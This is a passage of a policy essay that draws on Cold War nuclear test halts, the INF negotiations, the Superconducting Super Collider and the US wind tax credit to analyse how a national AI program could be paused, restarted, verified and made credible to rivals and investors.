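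Going ahead by default is more dangerous with AI than with missiles. A missile in a depot does nothing until someone launches it, and crews can later destroy it. An AI program that continued because talks had stalled might build a system its operators could not control, or one that thieves could copy before any treaty took effect. A law modeled on NATO's plan would therefore need a safety trigger that could halt the work whatever the rival did.

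Countable hardware is the hardest feature of NATO's offer to reproduce in an AI program. The closest equivalents are AI chips and the large data centers that hold them, but these also serve hospitals, banks and software companies, whereas the Pershing II had no civilian use. If a data center served only the program, a government could more easily agree to close it, and a rival could more easily check that it had closed.

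Even the INF Treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads, and by 1990 the United States was preparing to reuse the Pershing II's warhead design in a new bomb. Under an AI agreement, trained models and the knowledge of the people who built them would similarly survive the closure of a data center, so both governments would keep some ability to restart their programs.

The two sides also argued about what the hardware could do. The Soviet developers of the SS-23 had tested it only to 400 kilometers, below the INF Treaty's lower limit of 500, but they knew it could fly farther. AI developers could similarly get around a limit on computing power by using the same chips more efficiently. Negotiators would have to revise that limit regularly, which the treaty's fixed ranges did not require.

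In March 1987 the Soviet Union proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than the United States was then willing to accept. The United States would probably also resist inspections of an American AI program, because the program's suppliers would not want foreign inspectors near their trade secrets.

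## Nuclear test halts, 1958 to 1987

NATO kept its missile program going while it negotiated, but three times during the Cold War, the United States or the Soviet Union stopped some or all of its nuclear tests before the two sides had signed an agreement. Designers relied on tests to develop new warheads, so a halt slowed part of a military program, and the other side could at least partly verify the halt. It could then stop testing as well, or use the time to catch up.

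### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. Fear of radioactive fallout spread after a 15-megaton American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests.

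That summer, scientists from both sides agreed in Geneva that about 170 monitoring posts could detect most explosions. The next day, August 22, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, 1958). If the two sides then reached an agreement, the United States would extend the halt one year at a time, as long as inspections were working and wider arms control was progressing.

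All three countries hurried to complete tests before the talks opened on October 31. A week later, Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing. His terms allowed him to call off the American halt, but he kept to it.

In August 1959 the United States extended its halt by two months, to December 31. The Soviet Union then promised not to test until another country did. As Time pointed out, Washington had to either take the blame for testing first or let the halt continue. Pentagon officials and Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, wanted to resume testing. Rockefeller said that the country must not fall behind.

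In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, issued on December 29, Eisenhower (1959) said the halt would expire in two days and that the United States would then be "free to resume". He promised to announce any tests in advance and said that laboratory work on weapons would continue. The American halt lasted another 20 months. But the United States now promised only to give notice, so Soviet officials had to guess how long each president would resist the pressure to test.

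The negotiators could not agree on inspections. In January 1959 American scientists announced that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, so a treaty would need more inspections. Soviet diplomats called the announcement a diversion and saw it as an American excuse to leave the talks. The Americans were sincere, but their figures were wrong. Burr and Montford explain that Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and the work was so secret that the error took years to find.

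### Who exploited the halt

The Soviet Union announced on August 31, 1961, that it would test again, and did so the next day. On October 30 it exploded a bomb with the force of 50 million tons of TNT, the largest in history.

The Soviet Union had started preparing long before the announcement. In a discussion recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the American intelligence official Herbert Scoville estimated that it had been organizing the tests since the spring. He thought its designers had been working hard since 1958. The Soviet Union had kept negotiating in Geneva while it prepared to test, as opponents of a halt had feared.

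Moscow also had reason to think the Americans would end the halt first. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) judged that in early 1961 Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume testing soon and take the blame. That expectation was close to right. In May, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was arguing for new tests, and in early August President Kennedy told his National Security Council, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon". The estimate also gave weight to Soviet work on missile defenses and to the West Berlin crisis, in which Moscow wanted to look tough. The Soviet Union could have had all these motives without planning from the start to cheat. By the summer of 1961 each government thought the halt would probably end, and the Soviet Union was better prepared for that.

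American laboratories could respond quickly only on a small scale. The Nevada test site had no money for test readiness from June 1960 until early 1961, although it had funds for research on detecting underground explosions. On September 5, 1961, Kennedy asked for a first test larger than the first Soviet one, which he understood to be 100 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT). Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the weapons, said he could not arrange a large test before September 15. The test that day was 2.6 kilotons. The Soviet Union had carried out eleven tests by the time the United States carried out its second, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. American tests in the atmosphere began only in April 1962, though Kennedy's reluctance accounts for part of that delay.

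The surprise did less harm than might be expected from the numbers. Shortly beforehand, a panel of scientists had advised Kennedy that the United States would keep some technical lead for a while even without testing. In December, American and British experts still thought the United States was ahead overall, but warned that the Soviet Union could overtake it in two or three years unless the Americans tested in the atmosphere. A country with a smaller lead could have lost it before its test sites were ready. This supports Jervis's point about the hydrogen bomb, that a state able to survive being cheated can wait and see.

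### Kennedy's halt in June 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. They then tried again to negotiate a ban that would also cover underground tests, but could not agree on how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory. American negotiators asked for eight to ten and had permission to accept five. The Soviet Union offered two or three. In March 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the British ambassador that he would not allow any more than that, because he thought the inspectors would be spies.

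On June 10, 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He added that senior American and British envoys would soon go to Moscow. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". On July 2, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors. The envoys settled the text by July 25, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

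Kennedy's speech resembled graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT), a strategy the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a year earlier. Under GRIT, a government announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites the rival to respond, without making the step depend on a bargain. According to Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, the government then keeps taking steps even if the rival does nothing. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes a somewhat larger step. If the rival makes a hostile move, the government answers firmly enough to avoid looking weak, but not so harshly that it ends the exchange. Osgood also wanted each step to be small enough that the government could still defend itself.

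The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated the months after the speech as a test of this idea. The two governments traded gestures. The Soviet Union, for example, dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to giving Hungary's UN delegation full status. Most of the gestures required little sacrifice, and neither side gave up anything it might need later. By the fall the exchange had slowed. Etzioni attributed this to West German complaints, the approaching American election, and public hopes for agreement that were rising faster than the government wanted.

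Much of the treaty was ready before Kennedy announced the halt on June 10, though some writers give the halt much of the credit. *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, a 2013 Belfer Center article that urged President Obama to try a similar step with Iran, says that the halt "quickly led" to the treaty. However, the United States had already proposed ending tests in the atmosphere in 1959, 1961 and 1962. In November 1961 the Soviet Union had proposed a ban on tests in the three environments the treaty would cover, along with a separate halt to underground tests that the West would not accept. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had also agreed in private letters before June 10 to hold talks in Moscow. Khrushchev was quarreling with China, which was building its own bomb, and the chief American negotiator believed Khrushchev wanted a treaty partly to isolate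 China.

The speech still probably affected the timing. Until late that spring, Khrushchev had rejected a treaty that left out underground tests, but he proposed one 22 days after the speech. Kennedy's announcement gave him a public reason to change his mind. The 1963 case is therefore good evidence that a visible halt can help two governments finish an agreement that both already want, as in the trust dilemma. It is weaker evidence about a government that would rather race alone, because Kennedy gave up no underground tests and would have lost little if Khrushchev had ignored him.

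Even this modest halt was hard to police. The State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), written that July, cites the American reaction to signs of Soviet atmospheric tests in June as an example of the difficulty. Except in a flagrant case, evidence of a violation would probably stay ambiguous, and even if the United States became certain, it would have to justify leaving a treaty. A trigger that lets a government restart if its rival cheats therefore does not settle who decides that the rival has cheated.

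### The price of the treaty

Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, because their opposition could have sunk the treaty in the Senate. In April they had argued that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority only by testing in every environment. In August they changed their position. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they accepted its risks on condition that the government adopted four safeguards:

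- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" program of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories, with research programs good enough to attract and keep scientists
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

The Joint Chiefs were satisfied that the treaty let either side leave on 90 days' notice. Remembering the Soviet resumption of testing in 1961, they worried that the Soviet Union might break the treaty without warning and begin a large series of tests. Their most serious reservation was that "euphoria" in the West would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defense. Halting a program can weaken the political support that a government would need to restart it, even if every laboratory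 stays open.

The third safeguard, Safeguard C, is an early and unusually well-documented example of restart capacity. The AEC and its successors kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff ready in Nevada, in Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific. Burr and Montford put the total cost at between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended the program in 1993, or roughly $50 million to $100 million a year. The United States never used this capacity, because neither superpower resumed atmospheric testing.

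It is hard to say whether the readiness to resume testing kept the Soviet Union in the treaty. Soviet leaders, like the Americans, could meet most of their testing needs underground, so they had less reason to leave the treaty than they had had to end the moratorium in 1961. Readiness had a clearer effect in Washington, where it allowed people who distrusted Moscow to support a halt.

The other safeguards had drawbacks. Under the first one, underground testing became routine, and designers on both sides went on developing new weapons. Some explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders, but according to the National Security Archive (2013), the two governments mostly avoided criticizing each other publicly over possible breaches. China and France never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. The treaty had ended the most visible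 and poisonous part of the arms race, but the race continued, partly because of the safeguards.

### Gorbachev's halt, 1985 to 1987

In late July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until January 1, 1986, and would continue after that if the United States stopped too (United Nations, 1985).

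President Reagan refused to join. He said that the Soviet Union was ahead in modernizing its weapons (Papers Past, *Reagan not ready yet*), and invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test instead. *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (Matlock, 1985), a National Security Council staff memo, shows that officials were already preparing this invitation on July 18, before Gorbachev's announcement. Each government was therefore offering something it had already chosen for its own reasons.

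Soviet officials turned the invitation down. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that one of them asked why Soviet experts should "consecrate" American tests by attending. At the same news conference, a general declined to say how many Soviet tests the halt had cancelled, so outsiders could not tell how much testing the Soviet Union had given up. A country that had just finished a series of tests could stop for five months while giving up almost nothing, and Quek's experiments found that signals that required little sacrifice usually changed few minds.

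The Soviet Union gave up more as the halt went on. In January 1986 Gorbachev extended it until the end of March, and then promised not to test until the United States did. The United States tested on April 10. The next day the Soviet Union declared itself free to resume, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*. It did not resume. Gorbachev extended the halt again after the Chernobyl reactor accident later that month, and in August he extended it to January 1, 1987. This was close to Osgood's advice to continue for a while without a reply, although Gorbachev mostly repeated one step instead of adding new ones.

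By December 1986, the Soviet Union had counted 24 American tests since its halt began, including four that it said Washington had not announced. On December 8, senior officials including the defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, proposed in a memo (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986) resuming Soviet tests after the first American test of 1987. Moscow announced this policy ten days later. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the military was pressing Gorbachev to resume because it thought the country was falling behind. The Soviet Union tested again on February 26, 1987, after 19 months.

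Soviet and American accounts disagree about how much the halt affected the Soviet military. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *End to Soviet test ban*, a Soviet general, Gely Batenin, denied that it had weakened the country but admitted that it had come close to upsetting the military balance. An American critic argued in the Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* that the halt was propaganda and had not interfered with the Soviet weapons program. Both had reasons to make these claims, since the general was justifying new tests and the Heritage Foundation opposed a test ban.

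The testing that followed is consistent with the halt having done moderate harm to the Soviet program. Batenin promised only a "minimum number" of tests, but the Soviet Union had carried out 16 by mid-September, in under seven months. Officials described the latest as an effort to upgrade military technology. The pace suggests a backlog, but it does not show that the Soviet Union lost anything it could not recover, and its existing missiles worked as well in 1987 as they had in 1985.

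The Soviet halt gave the United States time for its own tests, but there is little sign that Washington saw it as an opportunity to outlast Moscow. The United States was already testing and kept going. The Reagan administration thought it needed the tests whatever the Soviet Union did, so a reciprocal offer could not persuade it to stop. In the worked model's terms, Washington was a state that would rather race alone, at least in testing.

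The halt also had little visible effect on the agreements that followed. The INF Treaty had mostly other causes, and talks on testing made progress only after the Soviet Union had resumed its tests. In September 1987, the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations by December 1 on ending nuclear tests, in the same week as the sixteenth Soviet test since the moratorium (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*). American analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media, thought Gorbachev had aimed his August 1986 extension of the halt mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States (FBIS, 1986).

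If the Soviet halt had a lasting effect, it was most likely on inspection. In 1963 Khrushchev had refused to allow a fourth inspection. In December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to check for cheating if the United States joined the halt. Reagan's spokesman refused to link inspections to a halt. But in 1986 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought an American scientist, Thomas Cochran, to the secret test site at Semipalatinsk, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. In 1989 Velikhov arranged for Americans to take radiation detectors aboard a Soviet cruiser, over the KGB's objections. Gorbachev favored more openness in general, so he might have allowed such visits without a halt, but the halt gave him something he wanted the Americans to check.

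### What a halt leaves behind

A test halt doesn't affect a country's existing weapons. In 1961 and 1985, each superpower could have destroyed the other with weapons it had already tested, so either could have survived a year or two of cheating by the other. If a government halted its AI program, its trained models would likewise keep working. Whether the government could safely wait would depend on how much better the rival's next model was likely to be, and a large improvement could matter more than a new warhead did.

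Research is harder to stop than testing. Eisenhower said openly that laboratory work would continue, and Soviet designers worked through the moratorium, which helped make a large series of tests possible when it ended. AI researchers could do even more during a halt, because they can try out a new training method on a small model with a few chips, whereas even a small nuclear explosion would break a complete test ban. If a halt covered only large training runs, ideas would accumulate, and the first large model afterward might be a bigger advance than any single step before the halt. The law could limit smaller experiments too, but a rival would find those limits much harder to check.

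AI chips also lose much of their value within several years as better ones come out, whereas an airfield on Johnston Island was still useful after 30 years. Keeping data centers idle would therefore cost far more than Safeguard C. A government could rent the chips to hospitals or companies and reserve the right to take them back, but then a rival would see a large stock of chips that could return to the program in a few weeks.

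Staff may be the hardest part of a halted program to keep. Weapons scientists had few other employers, and the safeguards paid laboratories to retain them. AI researchers whose program stops can move to a private company or abroad, taking most of the relevant knowledge with them. To keep them, the government would have to offer interesting work, such as research on evaluating and controlling models, and even that would preserve part of the program.

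In the worked model, the ability to restart discourages a rival that is waiting for the program to end. If the government could restart in time to halve the prize, the rival would keep waiting only if it saw more than a 60 percent chance of the program ending, up from 30 percent. The government would also need less trust in its rival before stopping. If a quick restart raised the value of holding back alone from 0 to 0.5 in the trust dilemma, the government would need to be only about 33 percent sure that its rival would hold back too, down from 50 percent.

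But a government that can restart quickly can also break an agreement quickly. If this raised the value of racing alone from 3 to more than 4, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the rival would have good reason to doubt any promise to stop. The danger depends on whether the other side can notice a restart and respond before it is complete. In 1961 the Soviet Union prepared for months to resume testing without Washington knowing, and the United States then needed two weeks to set off one small bomb. Sensors detected the first Soviet explosion almost at once, but by then the preparations were complete. For AI, a rival would need to see the preparations themselves, such as chips moving back to the program or a sudden rise in a data center's electricity use. Two governments could agree on a minimum time between announcing a restart and beginning one, but neither could rely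 on that promise unless it could see what the other was doing in the meantime.

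## Researchers and investors: the Superconducting Super Collider and the American wind tax credit

The American weapons laboratories could keep their scientists during a test halt because the government kept paying them. A new AI program would first have to recruit people and companies, and critics of easy cancellation doubt that many would join a program that a legislature might soon end.

Two American cases help test whether making a program easy to cancel weakens its credibility. The Superconducting Super Collider, a physics project, had no plan for ending it early, and Congress cancelled it in October 1993 after it had spent about $2 billion. The federal tax credit for wind power has had end dates written into law since 1992, yet the industry that depends on it grew from less than 1.5 gigawatts of capacity that year to more than 45 at the end of 2011.

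### The collider and its budget

The collider was to be a ring 87 kilometers around, near Waxahachie, Texas, in which magnets would steer two beams of protons into each other. Physicists wanted to use it to find the Higgs boson, or whatever else gives elementary particles their mass. The collisions would reach 40 trillion electronvolts, more than 20 times the energy of the largest American machine, the Tevatron at Fermilab near Chicago.

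The collider's planned energy of 40 TeV was partly a political choice, according to *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016), by a physicist and historian who spent years studying the project. The Reagan administration wanted to restore American leadership in particle physics. CERN, the European laboratory, was already building a tunnel that could later hold a 14 TeV collider, so a 20 TeV American machine would have been too close to it in energy. When costs rose in 1989, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky proposed cutting the energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars, but an advisory panel unanimously chose to keep it at 40. A smaller machine might have led Congress to ask why American physicists did not just join the European project.

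*Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics published within days of the cancellation, puts the early construction estimate at around $4 billion or a little more. Time's *The $2 Billion Hole* reports a rise from $5 billion to $11 billion. Some of the increase came from the way Congress funded the project. The collider had to compete for money every year and usually received less than it needed. It fell behind schedule, which raised its cost and made the next year's vote harder to win. An AI program that has to pass an annual review could have the same problem if the board used the review to trim the budget instead of deciding whether to continue.

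The annual votes were only part of the reason the collider was canceled. In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with it. Then the Cold War ended and the economy went into recession. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) emphasizes the pressure to cut the deficit. Physicists in other fields complained publicly about the cost. The managers did not have a working system for tracking costs and schedules until about 1992, by which time many in Congress thought the project was out of control.

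### Why Japan did not pay

Planners expected $2.6 billion to come from foreign governments and Texas, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*. Texas promised $900 million, which left about $1.7 billion for other countries, but no large foreign contribution arrived.

Japan was the main hope for foreign funding. In early 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which President Clinton would ask the Japanese prime minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, for $1 billion. According to memos Riordan found in Clinton's presidential library, the letter never went out because the National Security Council feared it would make the collider look more important to Washington than Japanese aid to Russia.

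Riordan's evidence suggests that Japan's absence had more to do with American diplomacy than with the risk that Congress would cancel the collider. Washington had announced the project as a way to beat other countries and then offered them a junior role in it, and when the time came to ask Japan for money, Washington had more important things to ask for. Japanese officials may also have distrusted Congress, since the memos record only American thinking. A foreign finance ministry had little reason to put $1 billion into a project that might not survive the next budget, while members of Congress wanted foreign money as a sign that the project deserved to survive, so each side could wait for the other indefinitely.

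Japan did contribute to CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), as did Canada, China, India, Russia and the United States. CERN's governing council required these commitments before it approved the machine in 1996. The council represents the member countries' ministries and usually decides by consensus, so the LHC never faced a yearly vote on its survival. The estimated cost still rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs to more than 4.3 billion, and the council dealt with a large overrun in 2001 without stopping work. Japan's choice fits the theory that partners prefer projects that are hard to cancel, but it could equally reflect a preference for a smaller bill or for being treated as a partner.

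The collider's end also shows how a competitor can outlast a program without trying to. European physicists had settled on their 14 TeV machine, the LHC, in 1984 and designed it at a leisurely pace. CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* notes that the cancellation left the LHC as the only candidate for a new high-energy collider of its kind. Continuing was cheap for CERN because it was digging the tunnel for another machine anyway. In the worked model, a rival with costs that low would continue even if it thought the other program was unlikely to end. Physicists found the Higgs boson at the LHC in 2012, when it was running at about half its design energy.

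### Who moved to Texas

The collider began having trouble attracting senior scientists years before it was cancelled. After 1988 many leaders of the group that had designed it returned to their tenured posts at universities and national laboratories. The group's director, Maury Tigner, went back to Cornell, although Riordan thinks Tigner might have been the best person to manage construction. The second tier of managers moved to Texas, along with many younger physicists without tenure.

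Fear of cancellation probably did little to keep physicists from joining the Super Collider laboratory, since the House was then voting for the project by more than three to one. Riordan gives more ordinary reasons. Many established physicists looked down on the Dallas area as a place for intellectual work, and a permanent move meant uprooting their families. The laboratory also hired engineers from the shrinking defense industry, and their methods clashed with the physicists' own, which put off other potential recruits.

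The staff who took the risk therefore mostly had no job to return to. Riordan does not follow them after 1993, so his account does not show how much the cancellation harmed them or whether it made their students warier of large government projects.

### How the wind credit pays

The owner of an American wind farm can subtract a set amount from its income tax for each kilowatt-hour the farm produces in its first ten years. The amount was 1.5 cents in 1992 and rises with inflation. It had reached 2.2 cents by 2012, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012). In Senate testimony titled *Wind Power and the Production Tax Credit*, Wiser (2007) estimated that the credit cut the cost of wind power by about a third.

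For most of the credit's history, a wind farm had to be running before the credit's end date to qualify. Congress let the credit expire in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and renewed it some months later each time. The table shows the new wind capacity added around each lapse. Most of the figures come from the industry's trade association, AWEA (2009), and the lengths of the lapses come from *Using the Federal Production Tax Credit to Build a Durable Market* (Wiser, Bolinger and Barbose, 2007). The 2005 figure comes from *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that supports the credit.

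| Credit expired | Length of lapse | Megawatts added in the last year before the slump | Megawatts added in the slump year | Change | Megawatts added the year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 6 months | 659 (1999) | 67 (2000) | −90% | 1,694 |
| December 2001 | 2 months | 1,694 (2001) | 412 (2002) | −76% | 1,672 |
| December 2003 | 9 months | 1,672 (2003) | 372 (2004) | −78% | 2,431 |

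A two-month lapse in the credit did about as much damage as a nine-month one, and the drop was worse in 2013, when Congress renewed the credit two days after it expired. New capacity fell by 92 percent that year, according to RMI, an energy research institute. Wind farms take a year or more to develop, so developers who could not tell in the summer of 2012 whether there would be a credit had little ready to build in 2013.

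Part of each slump also came from developers hurrying to finish projects before the deadline when they would otherwise have built them later. Averaged over two years, construction was roughly stable, at about 1,050 megawatts a year in 2001 and 2002 and about 1,020 in 2003 and 2004. In October 2012 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Renewable Electricity* reported forecasts of 10 to 12 gigawatts for that year and only 2 to 4 for 2013 even if Congress extended the credit.

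### Barradale's argument about bargaining

Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, attributes the slumps to uncertainty over whether the credit would return, rather than to the more obvious cause, that wind power lost money without it. Barradale argues that this uncertainty caused slumps because of the way developers and electric companies negotiate. An earlier working paper, *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, sets out the argument with round numbers.

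Suppose wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the tax credit is worth 2 cents. Most developers sell their power to a utility under a contract of about 20 years, and banks will rarely lend without one. If the credit is certain, developers can accept 3 cents, and competition among them usually keeps the price from going higher. If the credit has gone for good, the price is 5 cents, provided the power is worth that much to the utility.

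When nobody knows whether Congress will renew the credit, the developer and the utility cannot agree on a price. The banks assume that the credit will not come back, so the developer needs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The utility refuses to pay more than 3, because the developer would keep the extra 2 cents if Congress renewed the credit. For a 100-megawatt wind farm producing on average 35 percent of its maximum, that difference is about $6 million a year. The utility does better to wait for Congress, even if it would have paid 5 cents had there been no credit.

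A contract with one price if Congress renews the tax credit and another if it lapses would solve the problem. Barradale's interviews suggest that utilities avoided such contracts partly because they did not want regulators or Congress to learn what they would pay without the credit.

There is decent evidence that utilities captured the benefit. In early 2005 one utility asked developers for two bids, with and without the credit, and the bids differed by exactly the credit's value. In *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, Chen (2024) used a statistical model of the industry to estimate that utilities held about two-thirds of the bargaining power. This is less than Barradale's example assumes, but a utility has a reason to wait as long as it gets some of the benefit.

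The working paper claims that the swings are "unrelated to the underlying economics of wind", which goes too far. Barradale surveyed people in the industry in May 2006, and on average they estimated that a third of projects would go ahead if the credit disappeared forever. By that estimate, abolishing the credit would have cut construction by about 67 percent, not far short of the falls of 76 to 90 percent in the table. Chen finds that about 22 percent of wind farms would make no profit without the credit, and that the rest would make about half as much profit. Barradale's survey had a response rate of 8 or 9 percent, and respondents may have wanted either to seem self-sufficient or to protect their subsidy.

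The relevant comparison is with a credit that everyone knew would continue. Congress backdated every renewal, so a developer who built during a lapse would have received the credit anyway. Wiser and colleagues suspected that developers expected this and waited, and that both the slumps and the booms would have been smaller if the market had believed the credit was gone for good. If they were right, the slumps were largely unnecessary, because the credit developers were waiting for had in effect never stopped.

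A rival that tracked an AI program by counting its suppliers could wrongly conclude that the program was collapsing when contractors stopped signing in the first months after a sunset date passed without a vote. In 2013 American wind construction was at its lowest level in a decade, but by December a record number of new projects were under way, according to Breaking Energy's *Desperately Seeking Stability* (2014).

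### What the end dates did to investment

Chen's model estimates how investors would have behaved without any doubt about renewal. It infers their beliefs from how hard they rushed to build, and estimates that in 2011 they saw only about a 30 percent chance of renewal, although Congress had renewed the credit every time before. The measure is indirect, so anything else that made developers hurry that year could be mistaken for pessimism about renewal.

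In Chen's model, certain renewal of the tax credit would have cut new wind projects by 53 percent in 2011 and raised them by about 24 percent in each of the following seven years, with little change in the total. The end dates therefore led investors to build too early, with older and less productive turbines, rather than to stay away from wind farms. Chen estimates the loss to society at $5.9 billion.

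Chen also estimates what would have happened if the government had kept the same odds of renewal but told developers the outcome before they had to decide. This recovers only 14 percent of the loss. The other 86 percent comes from the real chance that the credit would end, which made waiting for better turbines less attractive. Announcing the decision early therefore fixes less of the problem than Barradale's argument might suggest. But Chen adds up losses over more than a decade, most of which come from rushing, while Barradale explains why contracts stop for months at a time.

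The years after 2004 help separate the effect of late renewals from the effect of short ones. Congress still renewed the credit for only a year or two at a time, but in 2005, 2006 and 2008 it did so before the credit expired. Construction grew every year until 2010. States were also requiring more renewable power during those years, so the credit does not explain all of the growth, but short renewals did not prevent growth when they came on time.

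The evidence is less encouraging for investments that take longer to pay off than a wind farm. Wiser and colleagues argue that the short renewals discouraged companies from building turbine factories in the United States, planning power lines and paying for long-term research. They estimated that an extension of five to ten years might lower the cost of building wind farms by 5 to 15 percent. Some of their evidence came from a survey of only 12 companies, all of which would have benefited from an extension. Companies did eventually build factories, and by 2012 the country could make about 13 gigawatts of turbines a year, more than any forecast of demand at the time.

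Contractors had to absorb the swings too. In *Blowing It* (2005), an article in the trade magazine EC&M, a manager at GE, one of the main turbine suppliers, said that developers stopped spending at the permit stage when it was unclear whether the credit would continue. A New York electrical contractor expected to survive a bad year because it had other work, but AWEA worried more about small firms that did little besides wind projects. As with the physicists in Texas, partners who could leave an unstable program were best able to join it.

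A distant end date offers little protection against a later legislature. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 promised long-term clean-energy subsidies, and Chen used that promise as a real-world counterpart to certain renewal. In July 2025 President Trump signed a budget law that ended the credit early for new wind farms. To qualify, developers had to begin construction by July 4, 2026, or have the farm running by the end of 2027. These deadlines again rewarded hurrying, although starting construction before a deadline is far easier than finishing.

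The wind evidence suggests that the worst interruptions came from leaving the renewal decision until the deadline or later, while the possibility that the credit would end mostly led investors to build earlier. Short horizons hurt factories and research more than wind farms. The possibility of cancellation probably did the collider less harm than rising costs and poorly chosen terms for partners. For the imagined AI law, the easiest improvement would be to hold the renewal vote in year three instead of year five. An early renewal would also discourage a rival that was waiting for the program to end, as it did in the worked model.

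The comparison is limited because the wind credit's end date affected only newcomers, whereas a sunset on an AI program would stop payments to everyone unless the contracts prevented it. Investors joined the wind credit before that date because, once they qualified, their payments were safe for ten years.

### Protecting partners when a program ends

The best evidence that protection works comes from comparing the wind credit with a less secure subsidy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Electricity Production Tax Credit* (2020) notes that owners whose projects qualified in time go on claiming the credit after its expiry date. Barradale reports that investors treated those ten years of payments as certain. City-owned utilities, which pay no income tax, could instead receive a cash payment meant to be equivalent. Congress had to approve that money every year, so lenders rarely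 counted it when deciding on a loan, although other differences between cities and private developers could also have mattered to them.

A government that wanted AI companies to build data centers would therefore get much less for its money if each year's payment depended on a milestone review. It could instead use the review only to decide whether to start new work, and set aside the money for existing contracts in advance. A board could still stop the program quickly, but the government would save less by doing so.

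Grace periods are a milder form of protection. After 2013, the government let wind farms that had begun construction before the credit expired still claim it if they started producing within two years of the expiry, and in 2016 it extended this to four years. Chen finds that this reduced the incentive to rush. For an AI program, a grace period would let suppliers finish a building or a chip order after the end date. A rival would want to know whether it also allowed a model's training to be finished.

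Guaranteed purchases protect a partner by promising it a customer. About three-quarters of American wind capacity at the end of 2006 was selling power under long contracts, and many banks had refused to lend without one. A government could likewise promise to buy a fixed amount of computing time for eight years and, if the AI program ended after five, use the remaining time for weather forecasting or medical research. This would keep the supplier in business without continuing the program, provided that officials could not quietly return the computing time to the AI program.

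Termination payments compensate a contractor when the government cancels a contract. The usual clause in American federal contracts lets the government cancel at any time. The contractor recovers its costs for the work done, plus a reasonable profit on it, but loses the profit it expected on the rest. These payments are adequate for a firm writing software to order, but they do much less for one that has borrowed money for a building and expected to repay it from future sales.

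A company that spends $8 billion on a data center might need $1 billion a year for eight years to recover it, ignoring interest. If its bank assumes that a five-year program will not be renewed, the company has to charge $1.6 billion a year. The government would hesitate to pay this, because if it renewed the program for three more years at that price, the company would receive $4.8 billion more than it needed. The wind developer and the utility were in the same standoff. A payment of $3 billion, owed only if the program lapses, would let the company charge $1 billion a year and still recover its money. It would serve the same purpose as the two-price contract that utilities would not sign.

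Neither Barradale nor Chen tested termination payments like these, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and on lenders' confidence in the ten-year credit. The payments also share the utilities' problem of revealing too much. From a published schedule, a rival could see what quitting would cost the government each year. If the amount fell sharply in year six, the rival would expect a serious debate about cancellation then.

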